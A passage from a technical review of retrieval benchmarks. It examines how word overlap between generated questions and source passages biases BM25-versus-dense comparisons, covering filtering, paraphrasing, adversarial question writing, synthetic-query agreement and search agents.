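| Dense | 0.9624 | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| Hybrid of the two | 0.9452 | 98.5% | 100% |

BM25 scores close to perfect, and hakari-bench suggests this is likely because the questions keep distinctive names, places and phrases from their passages. Its examples support this. A Portuguese question about the genetic origins of Portugal's typical beans repeats six consecutive words of its passage, "variedades de feijão típicas de Portugal". A Czech question about Shanghai's Pudong economic zone repeats five. A Bulgarian question asks which habitats the lynx prefers, and its passage contains the Bulgarian words for "habitats", "lynx" and "prefers", with an extra ending on "habitats".

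The collection also makes the task easy. It is far smaller than the 21 million passages that Karpukhin and colleagues searched, and it covers at least eight languages, so the right passage for a Czech question competes mostly with other Czech passages. BM25 would score lower on the same questions if it had to search all of Wikipedia. The task can hardly separate good retrievers, since BM25 and the dense retriever each put the right passage in the top ten for 194 of the 200 questions.

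### Hiding the passage or asking for other words

One way to reduce copying is to give the model a summary instead of the passage, as *ViDoRe Benchmark V2* did. This doesn't prevent copying completely, and *ViDoRe Benchmark V2* describes its largest set, 160 biomedical questions, as the "most extractive". The benchmark ranked models much as the first version had. But all 15 models in its results are neural retrievers that work from page images, so the comparison can't show whether hiding the text changed how BM25 ranks against them.

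Another option is to ask the model for a question that takes two or more passages to answer. The question then has to cover all of them, so it usually copies a smaller share of its words from each. BM25 may still find one of the passages easily, because one copied name can be enough.

The builder can also tell the model to use different words from the source. *Generating Diverse Q&A Benchmarks for RAG Evaluation with DataMorgana* (2025) introduced a question generator for testing retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers from retrieved text. Its settings include instructions to use the document's own terms ("similar-to-document") or completely different ones ("distant-from-document"). *The Cross-Lingual Cost* (2025) used the tool to build Arabic–English benchmarks on law and travel, with half the questions in each style.

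A builder who mixes the styles can score the two groups of questions separately, but still has to measure the word overlap, because the setting only shows which style the model was instructed to use. In a bilingual benchmark, for example, an Arabic question about an English document shares almost no words with it under either setting.

### Rejecting copied phrases

After generating questions, a benchmark builder can reject those that copy too much from their source. *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?* has one of the most fully documented pipelines of this kind. Its collection is 200 Wikipedia Featured Articles (articles that Wikipedia's editors rate among its best), each at least 3,000 words long.

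1. A program picks the evidence: one stretch of text, two stretches from different sections, or a whole section.
2. A Gemma 4 model with 26 billion parameters writes a question about it.
3. A filter rejects the question if its ROUGE-L score against the evidence exceeds 0.35, or if the two share any run of four words.
4. A second call to the model paraphrases the question.
5. The paraphrase has to pass the same filter, and only the paraphrase enters the benchmark.

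The researchers kept 1,945 of 2,306 questions, then chose a balanced set of 951: 250 about a single fact, 250 that name their subject only vaguely ("the commander"), 250 about a whole section and 201 that combine two sections.

The ROUGE-L limit is much weaker than it looks, because a long text lowers the score. The score is twice the number of words shared in order, divided by the combined length of question and text. A 12-word question whose words all occur, in order, in a text of *n* words scores 24/(12 + *n*), so the 0.35 limit can't reject it if the text has 57 words or more. The Portuguese bean question has 12 words and shares 7 of them, in order, with its 64-word passage, so it scores 14/76 = 0.18 and would pass.

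The final questions typically score between 0.02 and 0.13, which the researchers take as a sign that the questions are worded very differently from their evidence. But a 12-word question that shares seven words in order with a 100-word text also scores 0.125. Dividing the seven shared words by the question's length alone would give 0.58.

The four-word rule does more to prevent copying, and it would reject the bean question. It still allows any name or number of up to three words, and BM25 gives rare names the most weight. It can also reject a question for using a long name correctly. Four of the five words the Czech question shares with its passage are the name of the economic zone.

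### What BM25's hit rate can prove

BM25 ranks a correct chunk of text first for 36.3% of the 951 questions. The study calls this "the empirical proof" that the filters and the paraphrasing worked, but it doesn't report the rate before filtering, which is needed to support that claim. If the rate was already 40% for the raw questions, the filters achieved very little.

If the 951 questions are typical of the 1,945 survivors, rejection lowered the rate by at most about 10 points. Even if BM25 would have ranked a correct chunk first for all 361 rejected questions, including them would raise the rate only to (706 + 361)/2,306, or 46%. Any larger drop must come from the paraphrasing.

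Other features of the benchmark could produce a low rate even without the filters. Each article yields a dozen or more chunks that share many names and terms, so BM25 can easily rank a neighbouring chunk first. In *FormBench*, BM25's nDCG@10 drops from 0.47 when the wrong passages are random to 0.38 when they come from the same area of chemistry.

The vague questions also lower BM25's success rate by design. If BM25 failed on all 250 of them, it succeeded on 345 of the other 701, or 49%. The rate is even lower on QASPER, whose human-written questions were not filtered this way.

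The missing comparison would take little work. The program already has the evidence for every question, so the researchers could run BM25 on the raw questions, the questions that passed the first filter, and the paraphrases, all against the same chunks. Scoring both the raw version and the paraphrase of each surviving question would also separate the effect of rewording from the effect of rejecting questions.

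### Dropping the questions BM25 answers

If a builder still finds BM25 scoring too high and deletes every question for which it ranks the source first, BM25 will fail the benchmark whether or not it is a poor retriever.

Suppose BM25 ranks the right passage first for 700 of 1,000 questions and a dense retriever does so for 600. Both succeed on 480, only BM25 on 220, only the dense retriever on 120, and neither on 180.

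| Questions kept | Number | BM25 | Dense retriever |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 70% | 60% |
| Those BM25 missed | 300 | 0% | 40% |
| Those the dense retriever missed | 400 | 55% | 0% |
| Those at least one of them missed | 520 | 42% | 23% |

BM25 outperforms the dense retriever on the full set. The usual filter removes the questions BM25 answers, so BM25 scores zero and the dense retriever appears far better. Removing the questions the dense retriever answers has the opposite effect. Removing only the questions that both answer keeps the two in the right order, because each loses the same 480 successes. This still favors a third retriever that wasn't used in the filtering, because it loses only the successes it had among those 480.

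Filtering also raises the share of questions with wrong labels. If 30 of the 1,000 questions have a wrong label that no retriever can match, they make up 3% of the full set but 10% of the 300 that BM25 missed.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, found both problems in tests of language understanding. They used an algorithm called AFLite, which trains many simple classifiers on one model's internal representation of the test items and removes the items that most of the classifiers get right. They ran it with each of 18 models as the filter. On one dataset, most models scored 80–90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after the strongest filter.

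The models ranked differently depending on the filter, and a model did especially badly when the filter came from the same pretrained model. The items left after filtering were also disproportionately ones that human annotators disagreed on. Some of the changes in ranking are probably noise, since scores near chance differ little. The tests didn't involve retrieval, but selection works the same way there.

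Some builders instead filter out questions that are hard to match to their source. ARES, a framework for evaluating RAG systems, keeps only the generated questions for which a semantic search finds the source passage again. This removes unanswerable questions but favours retrievers that resemble the semantic search. Van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025) left out this step in *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* to see how unfiltered questions perform.

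### People writing against a live search system

People can write questions meant to defeat a search system instead of deleting the ones it answers. In *Trick Me If You Can* (Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2018), trivia enthusiasts wrote questions for Quizbowl, a contest in which each question is a paragraph of clues that starts with the hardest. As they typed, a screen showed the system's top five guesses and highlighted the words that led to them.

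One question writer began a question about Johannes Brahms by naming Karl Ferdinand Pohl, who had shown Brahms some pieces of music. The search system identified Brahms immediately because Pohl's name appears on the Brahms page. When the writer instead described Pohl as the archivist of the Vienna Musikverein, the system guessed Chopin. Later, the title "Variations on a Theme by Haydn" revealed the answer, so the writer gave the title in German.

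The set has 1,213 questions, 807 of them written against the word-search system and the rest against a neural network. To check that the questions were still fair, the researchers had experienced players answer 60 of them mixed with 60 ordinary ones. They got 89.7% of the new questions and 84.2% of the ordinary ones right, which is not a significant difference.

Questions written against the search system were harder for every system, and a neural model that nobody had targeted fell from 54.1% to 32.4%. Questions written against the neural network barely affected the search system. A likely reason is that a question must lose its telltale words to defeat a word search, and the neural models of 2018 relied on those words too. Current models may depend on them less, so the same writing method could now lower the scores of word-matching systems much more than those of other systems. Phang and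 colleagues also looked at two existing datasets that people had written against a model and found the targeted model at a similar disadvantage, though two datasets are limited evidence.

### Releasing every wording

REAL-MM-RAG keeps the easy questions and adds harder versions of them. Wasserman, Pony and colleagues (2025), in *REAL-MM-RAG*, built it from 8,000 pages of IBM financial and technical documents:

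1. A model that reads page images wrote ten questions and answers per page.
2. A second model removed questions that pointed to the page ("in Figure 5") or were too broad.
3. The second model reworded the remaining questions at three strengths, from small word changes to a new sentence structure, and checked each version against the original question and answer.

All four versions of a question have the same supporting page. The table gives nDCG@5, averaged over the four document sets. BM25 and the embedding model BGE-M3 search the page text plus written descriptions of the figures and tables. ColPali and ColQwen search the page images.

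| Retriever | Original | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 52.7 | 41.6 | 31.3 | 27.1 | 51% |
| BGE-M3 | 43.3 | 39.2 | 36.5 | 35.2 | 81% |
| ColPali | 71.3 | 65.3 | 60.3 | 56.6 | 79% |
| ColQwen | 78.9 | 72.5 | 68.2 | 65.3 | 83% |

BM25 beats BGE-M3 on the original questions and at level 1 but loses at levels 2 and 3. Someone choosing between them can look up the level closest to their own users' wording, which a filtered benchmark doesn't allow. Wasserman and colleagues use only level 3 for their main results because they say it better reflects real use, but they didn't compare the levels with real users' questions. Annotators judged whether a real user might ask each of 50 sampled questions, and 85% of the responses were yes. This shows that the questions are plausible, but not that the level 3 wording is typical. The same model also wrote and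 checked the rewordings, so some of the loss may come from changes in meaning that it missed.

Copied wording affects training too. Wasserman and colleagues reworded about half of ColPali's training questions and trained the model for one more pass. Its score rose from 56.6 to 65.7 on level 3 and from 71.3 to 76.7 on the original wording. An extra pass on the unchanged questions helped much less, so most of the gain came from the rewording.

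### Whether machine-written and human questions rank systems alike

Kendall's tau measures how closely two rankings agree. It is the share of pairs of systems that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders, so identical rankings score 1 and reversed rankings score −1.

The 2023 Deep Learning track at TREC provides the best test, because 31 systems answered both real and machine-written queries. Rahmani, Craswell and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Test Collections for Retrieval Evaluation*, compared how the systems ranked on 51 real queries and on 31 machine-written ones. With human relevance judgments for both sets, Kendall's tau was 0.82, which means the two rankings agreed on the order of about 91% of pairs of systems. Scores were generally higher on the machine-written queries.

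When only the passage behind each machine-written query counted as relevant, tau fell to 0.16, which means about 58% of pairs were in the same order. Many benchmarks use this cheaper labelling, and the NanoMMTEB-v2 task also has one right passage per question. In the TREC data, the judges rated an average of 17 passages "perfectly relevant" for each query that GPT-4 wrote, so source-only labels count nearly all of them as wrong. The source-only labels distorted the ranking more than the machine-written queries did.

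The agreement of 0.82 doesn't carry over to unchecked questions, because experts had picked the 31 queries from 97 candidates. Tau can also be high when one system is badly misplaced. If BM25 moved from 1st to 16th among 31 systems and the other systems kept their order, tau would still be 0.94.

*Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up on the same data, estimates that GPT-4's queries raised nDCG by 0.059 on average, after allowing for length and difficulty. It concludes that machine-written data distorts absolute scores more than rankings. It also finds that GPT-4's queries and labels favour systems built on GPT-4, whereas the 2024 paper found little or no such bias. The data include only 18 GPT-4 queries, too few to settle whether this bias exists.

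Other comparisons agree on the rankings but don't test the effect of sight of the page on BM25's position very well:

- *DisastIR* (2025), a benchmark on disaster management, reports a tau of 0.93 between model-written and human-written questions. Both writers worked from the same passage, so the human questions were back-formulated too.
- van Elburg and colleagues compared four settings of a single dense retriever, such as how many passages it returns. The average tau was 0.84 or 0.67, depending on how they scored the answers, but four settings make only six pairs and none of them uses word matching.
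- *AgentSearchBench* (2026), which tests search for AI agents suited to a task, found dense retrievers well ahead of word matching on both generated and realistic queries. BM25 had no lead on the generated queries for the realistic ones to overturn.

Kucia and Gawlik's study of the Warsaw chatbot is the clearest counterexample. It compared dense retrieval with a hybrid that adds BM25, using the same search software for both, and scored each by the share of questions with the right source in the top five results.

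| Retriever | Generated questions | Student questions |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 84.9% | 54.5% |
| Dense plus BM25 | 89.6% | 52.7% |

Adding BM25 raised the score by 4.7 points on the generated questions but did not raise it on the students' questions, where the time per query went from 1.57 to 2.70 seconds. A builder with only generated questions would have chosen the slower system for no benefit. The size of the generated set doesn't explain the difference in scores, because the system with BM25 never scored below 82.4% on 1,000 random subsets of 165 generated questions each.

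Only 165 of the 322 student questions had a fixed source page, so the hybrid's deficit of 1.8 points amounts to three questions, and a small real benefit could have gone undetected. The hybrid's results on the student questions also match those of a dense retriever running on different software, to three decimals on all five measures. Such a match is unlikely by chance and may be a copying error in the results table.

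The students' questions were also concentrated on a few topics, with a quarter of the 165 about the academic calendar. Returning the five most requested pages for every question would have scored 54.5%, the same as the best retriever. Kucia and Gawlik say BM25 didn't help because the students' questions were short. They didn't measure word overlap, so they can't separate the effect of short questions from the effect of wording that copies the source less.

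## How much overlap a benchmark should keep

Rewording questions, filtering them or collecting new ones can reduce a benchmark's overlap to almost any level, so its builder has to decide how much to keep. If users usually know the name of what they are looking for, a benchmark whose questions leave out names will favour retrievers that are bad at finding names.

### Questions that depend on a name

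In *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers*, Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues (2021) built EntityQuestions, a test set of very simple questions such as "Where was Arve Furset born?" They chose 24 kinds of fact from Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia, and sampled up to 1,000 facts of each kind that also appear in a Wikipedia sentence. They used a fixed template to turn each fact into a question. The table gives top-20 accuracy for BM25 and for two versions of DPR, the dense retriever of Karpukhin and colleagues.

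| Questions | DPR, trained on Natural Questions | DPR, trained on four datasets | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 80.1 | 79.4 | 64.4 |
| EntityQuestions, average of 24 types | 49.7 | 56.7 | 72.0 |
| What is the capital of …? | 77.3 | 78.9 | 90.6 |
| Where was … born? | 25.4 | 41.8 | 75.3 |
| Who is …'s child? | 19.2 | 33.8 | 85.0 |

DPR led BM25 by 16 points on Natural Questions but trailed it by 22 on EntityQuestions. The overlap in EntityQuestions comes from naming the subject, not from copying the page's wording. Nobody can ask where Arve Furset was born without using the name, and the rest of the question is a few common words.

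To find the cause, Sciavolino and colleagues grouped the subjects by how many Wikipedia links point to them. DPR did well on the most-linked subjects and much worse on obscure ones, while BM25's accuracy varied less. They then trained DPR further on up to 8,000 birthplace questions about other people, whose names shared no words with the names in the test questions. Its accuracy on birthplace questions rose from 25.4% to 73.9%, close to BM25's 75.3%. Training on a different wording ("What is the birthplace of …?") gave a similar result, 74.7%. DPR could therefore learn to handle unfamiliar names, but only for kinds of question it had trained on.

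The extra training lowered accuracy on Natural Questions from 80.1% to 62.8%, and the average over all 24 types reached only 56.2%. Most of the benefit came from retraining the network that encodes passages. Retraining that network alone gave 72.8% on birthplaces, while retraining only the network that encodes questions gave 45.4%. Before the extra training, the vectors of passages about births lay close together, so no change to the question's vector could separate them well.

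Retrievers have improved a great deal since 2021. *Benchmarking Information Retrieval Models on Complex Retrieval Tasks* (Killingback and Zamani, 2025) includes a more recent test of questions full of names. In SetOps, one of the eight difficult tasks in its CRUMB collection, the retriever has to find Wikipedia pages for requests such as "books by Leo Tolstoy written in 1863". BM25 scored an nDCG@10 of 0.197 and beat five of the six dense retrievers. The exception was GTE Qwen 7B, which scored 0.227. Two learned sparse retrievers, which match individual tokens as BM25 does but weight them with a neural network, scored 0.217 and 0.231.

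The best dense models can thus hold their own on such questions, but a builder can't assume that a given model will. (SetOps isn't a pure test of names, because many of its requests also contain "and", "or" or "not", which dense retrievers often handle badly.)

Word matching also helps with ordinary questions. Lee and colleagues left the sentence in its surrounding text for a tenth of their training examples, and they also tried other proportions. Always hiding the sentence lowered final-answer accuracy on Natural Questions by almost 10 points, because the retriever never learned that repeated phrases are a strong signal. Never hiding it lowered accuracy by 6 points, to about the level of BM25.

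The 10% that worked best was a training setting in 2019, so it doesn't show how much overlap a test should have. But the test questions were real Google searches, and a retriever that hadn't learned to match words did much worse on them. A benchmark whose questions shared no words with their source pages couldn't have revealed that weakness.

### Company documents under paraphrase

*BM25 Wins at Scale*, from July 2026, is the strongest recent evidence for keeping exact terms. Its 500 questions are about a fictional company's files and stayed the same as the collection grew from 1,144 to 511,959 documents. The score measures how complete the final answer is, and is zero if the answer is wrong. BM25 led dense retrieval by 74.7 to 58.1 on the smallest collection and by 50.5 to 29.9 on the largest. After paraphrasing, BM25 still led by 10 to 12 points, but that result comes only from the two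 smallest collections.

Part of that lead comes from 326 traps that the researchers planted in the collection. These documents cover the same subject as the right document but give the wrong version, date or decision. For example, the travel policies of March 2025 and May 2025 mean almost the same thing, so a dense retriever gives them similar vectors. If a question asks about the May policy, BM25 can tell them apart by the word "May". Exact matching has an advantage in any collection like this, however the questions are phrased.

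The researchers' method for finding traps had partly the opposite effect, because every trap came from BM25's top 200 results for the question. When they later let the dense retriever search the full collection for 90 of the questions, it found only 57 of 431 known misleading documents. Many documents that mislead dense retrieval were therefore missing from the small collections used for the paraphrase test.

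Two other limits matter more. The paper doesn't report how much overlap the paraphrases removed, so the paraphrasing may have been mild. The dense retriever was also small, with 0.6 billion parameters. In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) found that an 8-billion-parameter version of the same model had an nDCG@10 two and a half times as high on their questions. BM25's result against the small retriever supports including it in any test of search over company files, but doesn't show that it would beat a large dense model there.

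### Benchmarks whose questions share few words with the answer

Someone who remembers a film's plot but not its title will describe scenes that the film's Wikipedia page may never mention. Such tip-of-the-tongue queries make up one of CRUMB's eight tasks. The table gives nDCG@10 for each task.

| CRUMB task | Query | BM25 | Best neural retriever | BM25's score as a share of the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
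| Tip-of-the-tongue | A half-remembered film or show | 0.011 | 0.305 | 4% |
| Theorem retrieval | A maths problem | 0.021 | 0.374 | 6% |
| Code retrieval | A programming problem | 0.041 | 0.395 | 10% |
| Legal QA | A housing question and a US state | 0.064 | 0.428 | 15% |
| StackExchange | A long forum question | 0.088 | 0.327 | 27% |
| Clinical trials | A patient's history | 0.224 | 0.468 | 48% |
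| Paper retrieval | A paragraph describing a research need | 0.376 | 0.457 | 82% |
| SetOps | A request combining several conditions | 0.197 | 0.231 | 85% |
| Average | | 0.128 | 0.346 | 37% |

The StackExchange and theorem tasks come from BRIGHT, an earlier benchmark for questions where finding the right text takes reasoning. A question may be a forum post whose supporting page explains the principle behind the answer, or a maths problem whose supporting page states a theorem that solves it. Killingback and Zamani merged the forum subjects into one collection and dropped questions whose labels they couldn't carry over, so the scores in the table are for their modified version, not the original BRIGHT. They made these changes partly because each forum subject in BRIGHT had only about 500 source documents, far fewer than a real search system would handle.

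GTE Qwen 7B had the best average as of 2025, 0.346, though newer models may well have passed it. Retrievers that can only match words score far enough below 0.346 to show that they fail on many of these tasks.

The wording of the questions explains only part of BM25's low scores. On Legal QA, BM25 scored 0.064 when the researchers split the state statutes into short chunks and 0.279 when they kept longer sections whole. GTE Qwen 7B's score rose only from 0.428 to 0.457. The questions stayed the same, although the number of documents and the labels changed. BM25 also ran with its default settings throughout, which can lower its scores considerably on long documents.

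### A realistic mix or a deliberate stress test

Builders disagree, with good arguments on both sides, about whether a benchmark should reproduce the questions people ask or concentrate on the ones systems get wrong.

Killingback and Zamani argue that benchmarks based on search logs are limited by the search engines that produced the logs. People mostly type queries they expect the engine to handle, so a log contains few descriptions of half-remembered films. A benchmark with the same mix of queries will reward retrievers for what search engines could already do. Scores on such a benchmark can also get so close to the maximum that they no longer distinguish between good retrievers, as has happened with the multilingual Wikipedia task in NanoMMTEB-v2.

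*Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* reserved 100 of the 500 test questions in its PDF benchmark, MADQA, for ones that no model could answer at the time. It filled most of the remaining places with the questions that best separated strong models from weak ones. A test chosen this way stays useful for longer, but its scores don't estimate how often a system would succeed for real users, because the selection depended on which questions systems had failed.

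The other camp can point to CRUMB's average, which weights each task equally, so 69 theorem queries count as much as 6,753 legal ones. No organisation has users who search in that proportion. BM25 trails the best average by 0.22, but on SetOps, which searches only entity pages, it trails by 0.03. A cheap word index might be the sensible choice for someone who only does that kind of search.

The disagreement mostly goes away once the builder decides what the score is for. A benchmark meant to help choose a search system for a known group of users needs a realistic mix of questions. To find out whether retrievers can do something at all, the builder needs a stress test that targets a particular suspected weakness, which may be something other than handling low overlap. EntityQuestions, for example, is a stress test because its random facts probably include far more obscure people than a search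 log would, and dense retrievers find it difficult because it requires matching exact words.

A builder who needs both can make two sets and publish a score for each. An average of the two scores would not reflect anyone's actual use, and a retriever that is excellent with names and very poor with descriptions could get the same average as one that is mediocre at both.

### Setting a target from real questions

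Under MADQA's guidelines, question writers had to be specific enough to pinpoint one answer without revealing the source "too easily", so each writer judged how much overlap to allow. A benchmark builder who can get a few hundred real questions can instead use them to estimate the share of real questions in each overlap band, as for reweighting, and then choose benchmark questions to match those shares.

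The distribution of overlap across questions matters more than the average. An average of 50% could mean that every question shares half its words with its page, or that half the questions share all their words and the rest share none. BM25 couldn't find the pages for the questions that share none.

Suppose a builder samples 250 logged questions and finds passages for 200 of them, of which 50 have low overlap, 90 medium and 60 high. The target is then 25%, 45% and 30%. The builder has 1,000 candidate questions, of which 100 are low, 300 medium and 600 high. Because the 100 low-overlap questions must make up a quarter of the benchmark, it can have at most 400 questions, and the builder must discard the other 600. Collecting 67 more low-overlap questions would raise the limit to about 667, the most that the 300 medium-overlap questions allow. Reweighting the scores, as for a finished benchmark,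 would keep all 1,000 questions but widen the confidence intervals.

The target is uncertain. With 200 questions, a share of 25% has a margin of error of about six points. The 50 other questions, for which nobody found a passage, are a bigger worry. Their passages may have been hard to find because they use different words from the questions. If none of the 50 had low overlap, the share across all 250 questions would be 20%, and if all of them did, it would be 40%. More annotation work on those 50 would be more useful than a larger sample.

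The source of the sample can also bias the target. Users of a keyword search box may have learned to type keywords, as Killingback and Zamani's argument implies. If the new system will take full-sentence questions, messages to a help desk or chat assistant better represent what people will ask.

To reach the target overlap, selecting or collecting questions is safer than rewording them, because rewording tends to remove names that real users would type. As a final check, the builder can run BM25 and a dense retriever on both the sample of real questions and the benchmark. If one retriever leads by 15 points on the real questions but trails on the benchmark, the two sets differ in something besides overlap.

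### Systems that rewrite the question

All of this assumes that the retriever receives the user's question. In many systems, a language model now reads the question and writes the search query.

An early example is Generation-Augmented Retrieval (GAR), which Mao and colleagues introduced in 2020. For each question, a language model trained on question–answer data generates a possible answer, a sentence that might contain the answer, and the title of a page that might contain it. GAR appends each of these to a separate copy of the question, runs three BM25 searches and merges the results. For "what is the name of wonder womans mother?", the model generated the wrong answer, "Mother Magda" (the answer is Queen Hippolyta), but it also generated the correct title, "Wonder Woman", which helps BM25 find the page.

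With the same BM25 and the same user questions, GAR's additions raised top-20 accuracy on Natural Questions from 62.9% to 74.4%, while DPR scored 80.1%. On TriviaQA, GAR reached 80.4%, about the same as DPR's 80.2%.

Mao and colleagues used ROUGE-1, an F-score for shared single words on a scale from 0 to 100, to measure how adding a sentence to the questions changed their overlap with the supporting passages. The original questions scored 6.00 and the expanded ones 13.21. Part of that rise only reflects length, because longer queries can reach higher scores. Against a 100-word passage, a 12-word query can score at most 21 and a 40-word query at most 57.

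Rewriting queries with a language model doesn't help every retriever. Killingback and Zamani had Gemma 3 27B turn CRUMB's queries into draft answers, imitation documents or long chains of reasoning. Weaker retrievers often scored higher, but all three methods lowered the scores of the strongest, GTE Qwen 7B. Killingback and Zamani suggest that a strong retriever already connects the query with the right topics, so the added text mainly dilutes the query or introduces mistakes.

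### Search agents on a fixed collection

A search agent sends a query, reads the results and writes new queries until it is ready to answer. BrowseComp-Plus is the best-documented test of how retrievers perform in this setting. It takes its questions from BrowseComp, a set of deliberately obscure questions that combine several clues, and replaces the open web with a fixed collection of 100,195 documents. Chen and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 model look for web pages supporting each clue, and human annotators then checked them. After this process, 830 of BrowseComp's 1,266 questions remained.

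When Chen and colleagues submitted each full question as a single query, BM25 had an nDCG@10 of only 1.6 out of 100, compared with 20.3 for the dense retriever Qwen3-Embedding-8B. They then gave both retrievers to agents, which could search any number of times and saw five results per search. The table shows how often the agents' final answers were right.

| Model writing the queries | Searches per question (BM25 / dense) | Accuracy with BM25 | Accuracy with dense retriever |
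|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.9 / 0.9 | 3.5% | 10.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.4 / 8.7 | 14.6% | 35.4% |
| o3 | 25.9 / 24.0 | 49.3% | 63.5% |
| GPT-5 | 23.2 / 21.7 | 55.9% | 70.1% |

Dense retrieval beat BM25 with every model, but the ratio between them shrank from three to one with Qwen3-32B to five to four with GPT-5. The gap in the share of supporting documents found narrowed even more. With the full question as the query, BM25's top 100 results contained 4.7% of these documents, and the dense retriever's contained 47.7%. GPT-5's searches, which returned about 110 results per question, found 61.7% with BM25 and 79.0% with the dense retriever. The collection and the original questions were the same, so the low overlap of those questions is a poor guide to how BM25 performs with a capable agent.

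BM25's remaining deficit came partly from its settings. Hsu, Yang and Lin (2026), in *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini*, pointed out that the documents average over 5,000 words, while the default settings suit short passages. In a document of average length, ten occurrences of a word count 1.7 times as much as one when *k*<sub>1</sub> = 0.9. When *k*<sub>1</sub> = 25, the value the researchers chose, ten occurrences count 7.4 times as much, so a document about a subject can outrank one that mentions it in passing. They also raised *b* to 1, which applies the full discount for length. On 100 questions, the new settings raised the accuracy of an agent using GPT-5.4 from 64% to 82%.

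Hsu and colleagues combined these settings with a new interface that lets the agent page through up to 1,000 results and open any document. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 58.3% to 74.6%, slightly above the 73.0% of Chen and colleagues' dense agent. (The baseline figures differ a little from those in the table because a different model judged the answers.) The newer GPT-5.5 reached 83.1% with the same BM25 set-up.

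That result doesn't yet show that BM25 is better. A lead of 1.6 points on 830 questions is within the noise, and the dense retriever wasn't tested with the new interface. The interface probably accounts for much of the gain, because the GPT-5 agent saw about the same share of the supporting documents as before (62.7% against 61.7%) but could now read them in full, whereas the earlier agents saw only the first 512 tokens of each. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, a tool for opening whole documents raised GPT-4.1's accuracy with dense retrieval from 35.4% to 43.6%, so an agent using dense retrieval would probably gain from the new interface too. Hsu and colleagues also tuned BM25 on 100 of the benchmark's own questions, which may have raised its score slightly.

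*SAGE* (2026), another benchmark for research agents, found BM25 consistently ahead of dense retrievers. It attributes the difference from BrowseComp-Plus partly to query style, since its agents broke the question into keywords while those in BrowseComp-Plus wrote sub-questions in ordinary language. It also notes that the dense index in BrowseComp-Plus covers only the first 4,096 tokens of each document. This can help dense retrieval when answers come early, because BM25 also indexes all the irrelevant text that follows. These explanations are plausible, but testing them would require running one agent with both styles of query on the same collection.

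The collection affects BM25's score. Chen and colleagues filled theirs with Google results for sub-questions of the benchmark's questions, which makes the questions' topic words unusually common in it and lowers their IDF weights. When they added over nine million general web pages, BM25's nDCG@10 on the full questions rose from 1.6 to 3.1, while the dense retriever's fell from 20.3 to 16.4. Some of that fall may be unfair, because none of the new pages had labels and all counted as wrong.

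### Measuring overlap on the queries the retriever receives

When a system writes its own queries, the retriever is affected by the overlap between the supporting page and those queries, not the user's question. Suppose a user asks "Who built the lighthouse at Varnholm?" and an agent, after seeing the unhelpful painters passage, searches for "Varnholm beacon constructed". The user's question shares one of its three content words with the Krol passage, while the agent's query shares all three, and BM25 ranks the passage first.

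An evaluator can log every query and take the best overlap that any of them reached with supporting document *d*:

$$O(d)=\max_i\ \text{weighted share}(q_i,d)$$

Short queries can inflate this figure. A two-word query will often have 100% overlap with a 5,000-word document and with thousands of others, so the evaluator should also record the document's best rank. Reporting the first query separately helps, because that query draws only on the question and the model's own knowledge. Later queries contain words the agent picked up from earlier results, so high overlap there may reflect successful searching.

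When an evaluator compares two retrievers by having an agent search with each, the queries differ too, because the agent writes different queries when it sees different results. The evaluator can separate the two effects by replaying the logged queries. The dense retriever gets the queries the agent wrote while using BM25, and BM25 gets those it wrote while using the dense retriever. If the dense retriever does better on both sets of queries, its advantage doesn't depend on which retriever the agent was using when it wrote them.

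In one experiment, *BM25 Wins at Scale* forced an agent's first search to use the original question, so its first five results were identical to those of plain BM25. The gain over plain BM25 therefore comes from the agent's later searches and reading. On 150 questions and the full collection, the agent scored 69.4 and plain BM25 scored 54.8, with an interval of 9 to 20 points for the gain. The agent found at least one right document for 78.0% of the questions, compared with 71.6% for plain BM25. The same test with a dense retriever would show whether the agent reduces BM25's dependence on the user's wording or improves any retriever.

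Some agents search files directly instead of using a ranked index, an approach that *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) calls direct corpus interaction. These searches depend on exact wording even more than BM25 does. Yet on the paraphrased questions in the smallest collection, the file-searching agent in *BM25 Wins at Scale* scored 73.3, ahead of BM25 at 63.9 and dense retrieval at 51.8. Its search tool could only find exact strings, but the agent could try another string when the first one failed. On the full collection, with the original wording, it scored only 30.7, because a list of up to 30 unranked matches is little use among half a million documents.

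BM25's settings should also suit the queries that agents write. *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research* (2026) measured the effect of those settings on BrowseComp-Plus using the full original questions, which differ from agents' queries. It then ran an agent under several settings, and other evaluators should do the same.

Someone building a Wikipedia benchmark for agents can try these measurements on BrowseComp-Wikipedia. *CORE* (2026) describes a version with 232 questions and 6,083,989 articles from November 2023. It has only 388 labelled question-article pairs, fewer than two per question on average, so an agent that finds the answer in an unlabelled article gets no credit for retrieval.

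The agent's instructions also change the overlap. Hsu and colleagues told theirs to "prefer short lexical searches", which suits BM25, but a dense retriever might do better with full sentences. A fair comparison gives each retriever the query style that works best for it, chosen on separate questions. If a search index will mainly serve agents, the sample that sets the benchmark's overlap should come from the agents' query log.
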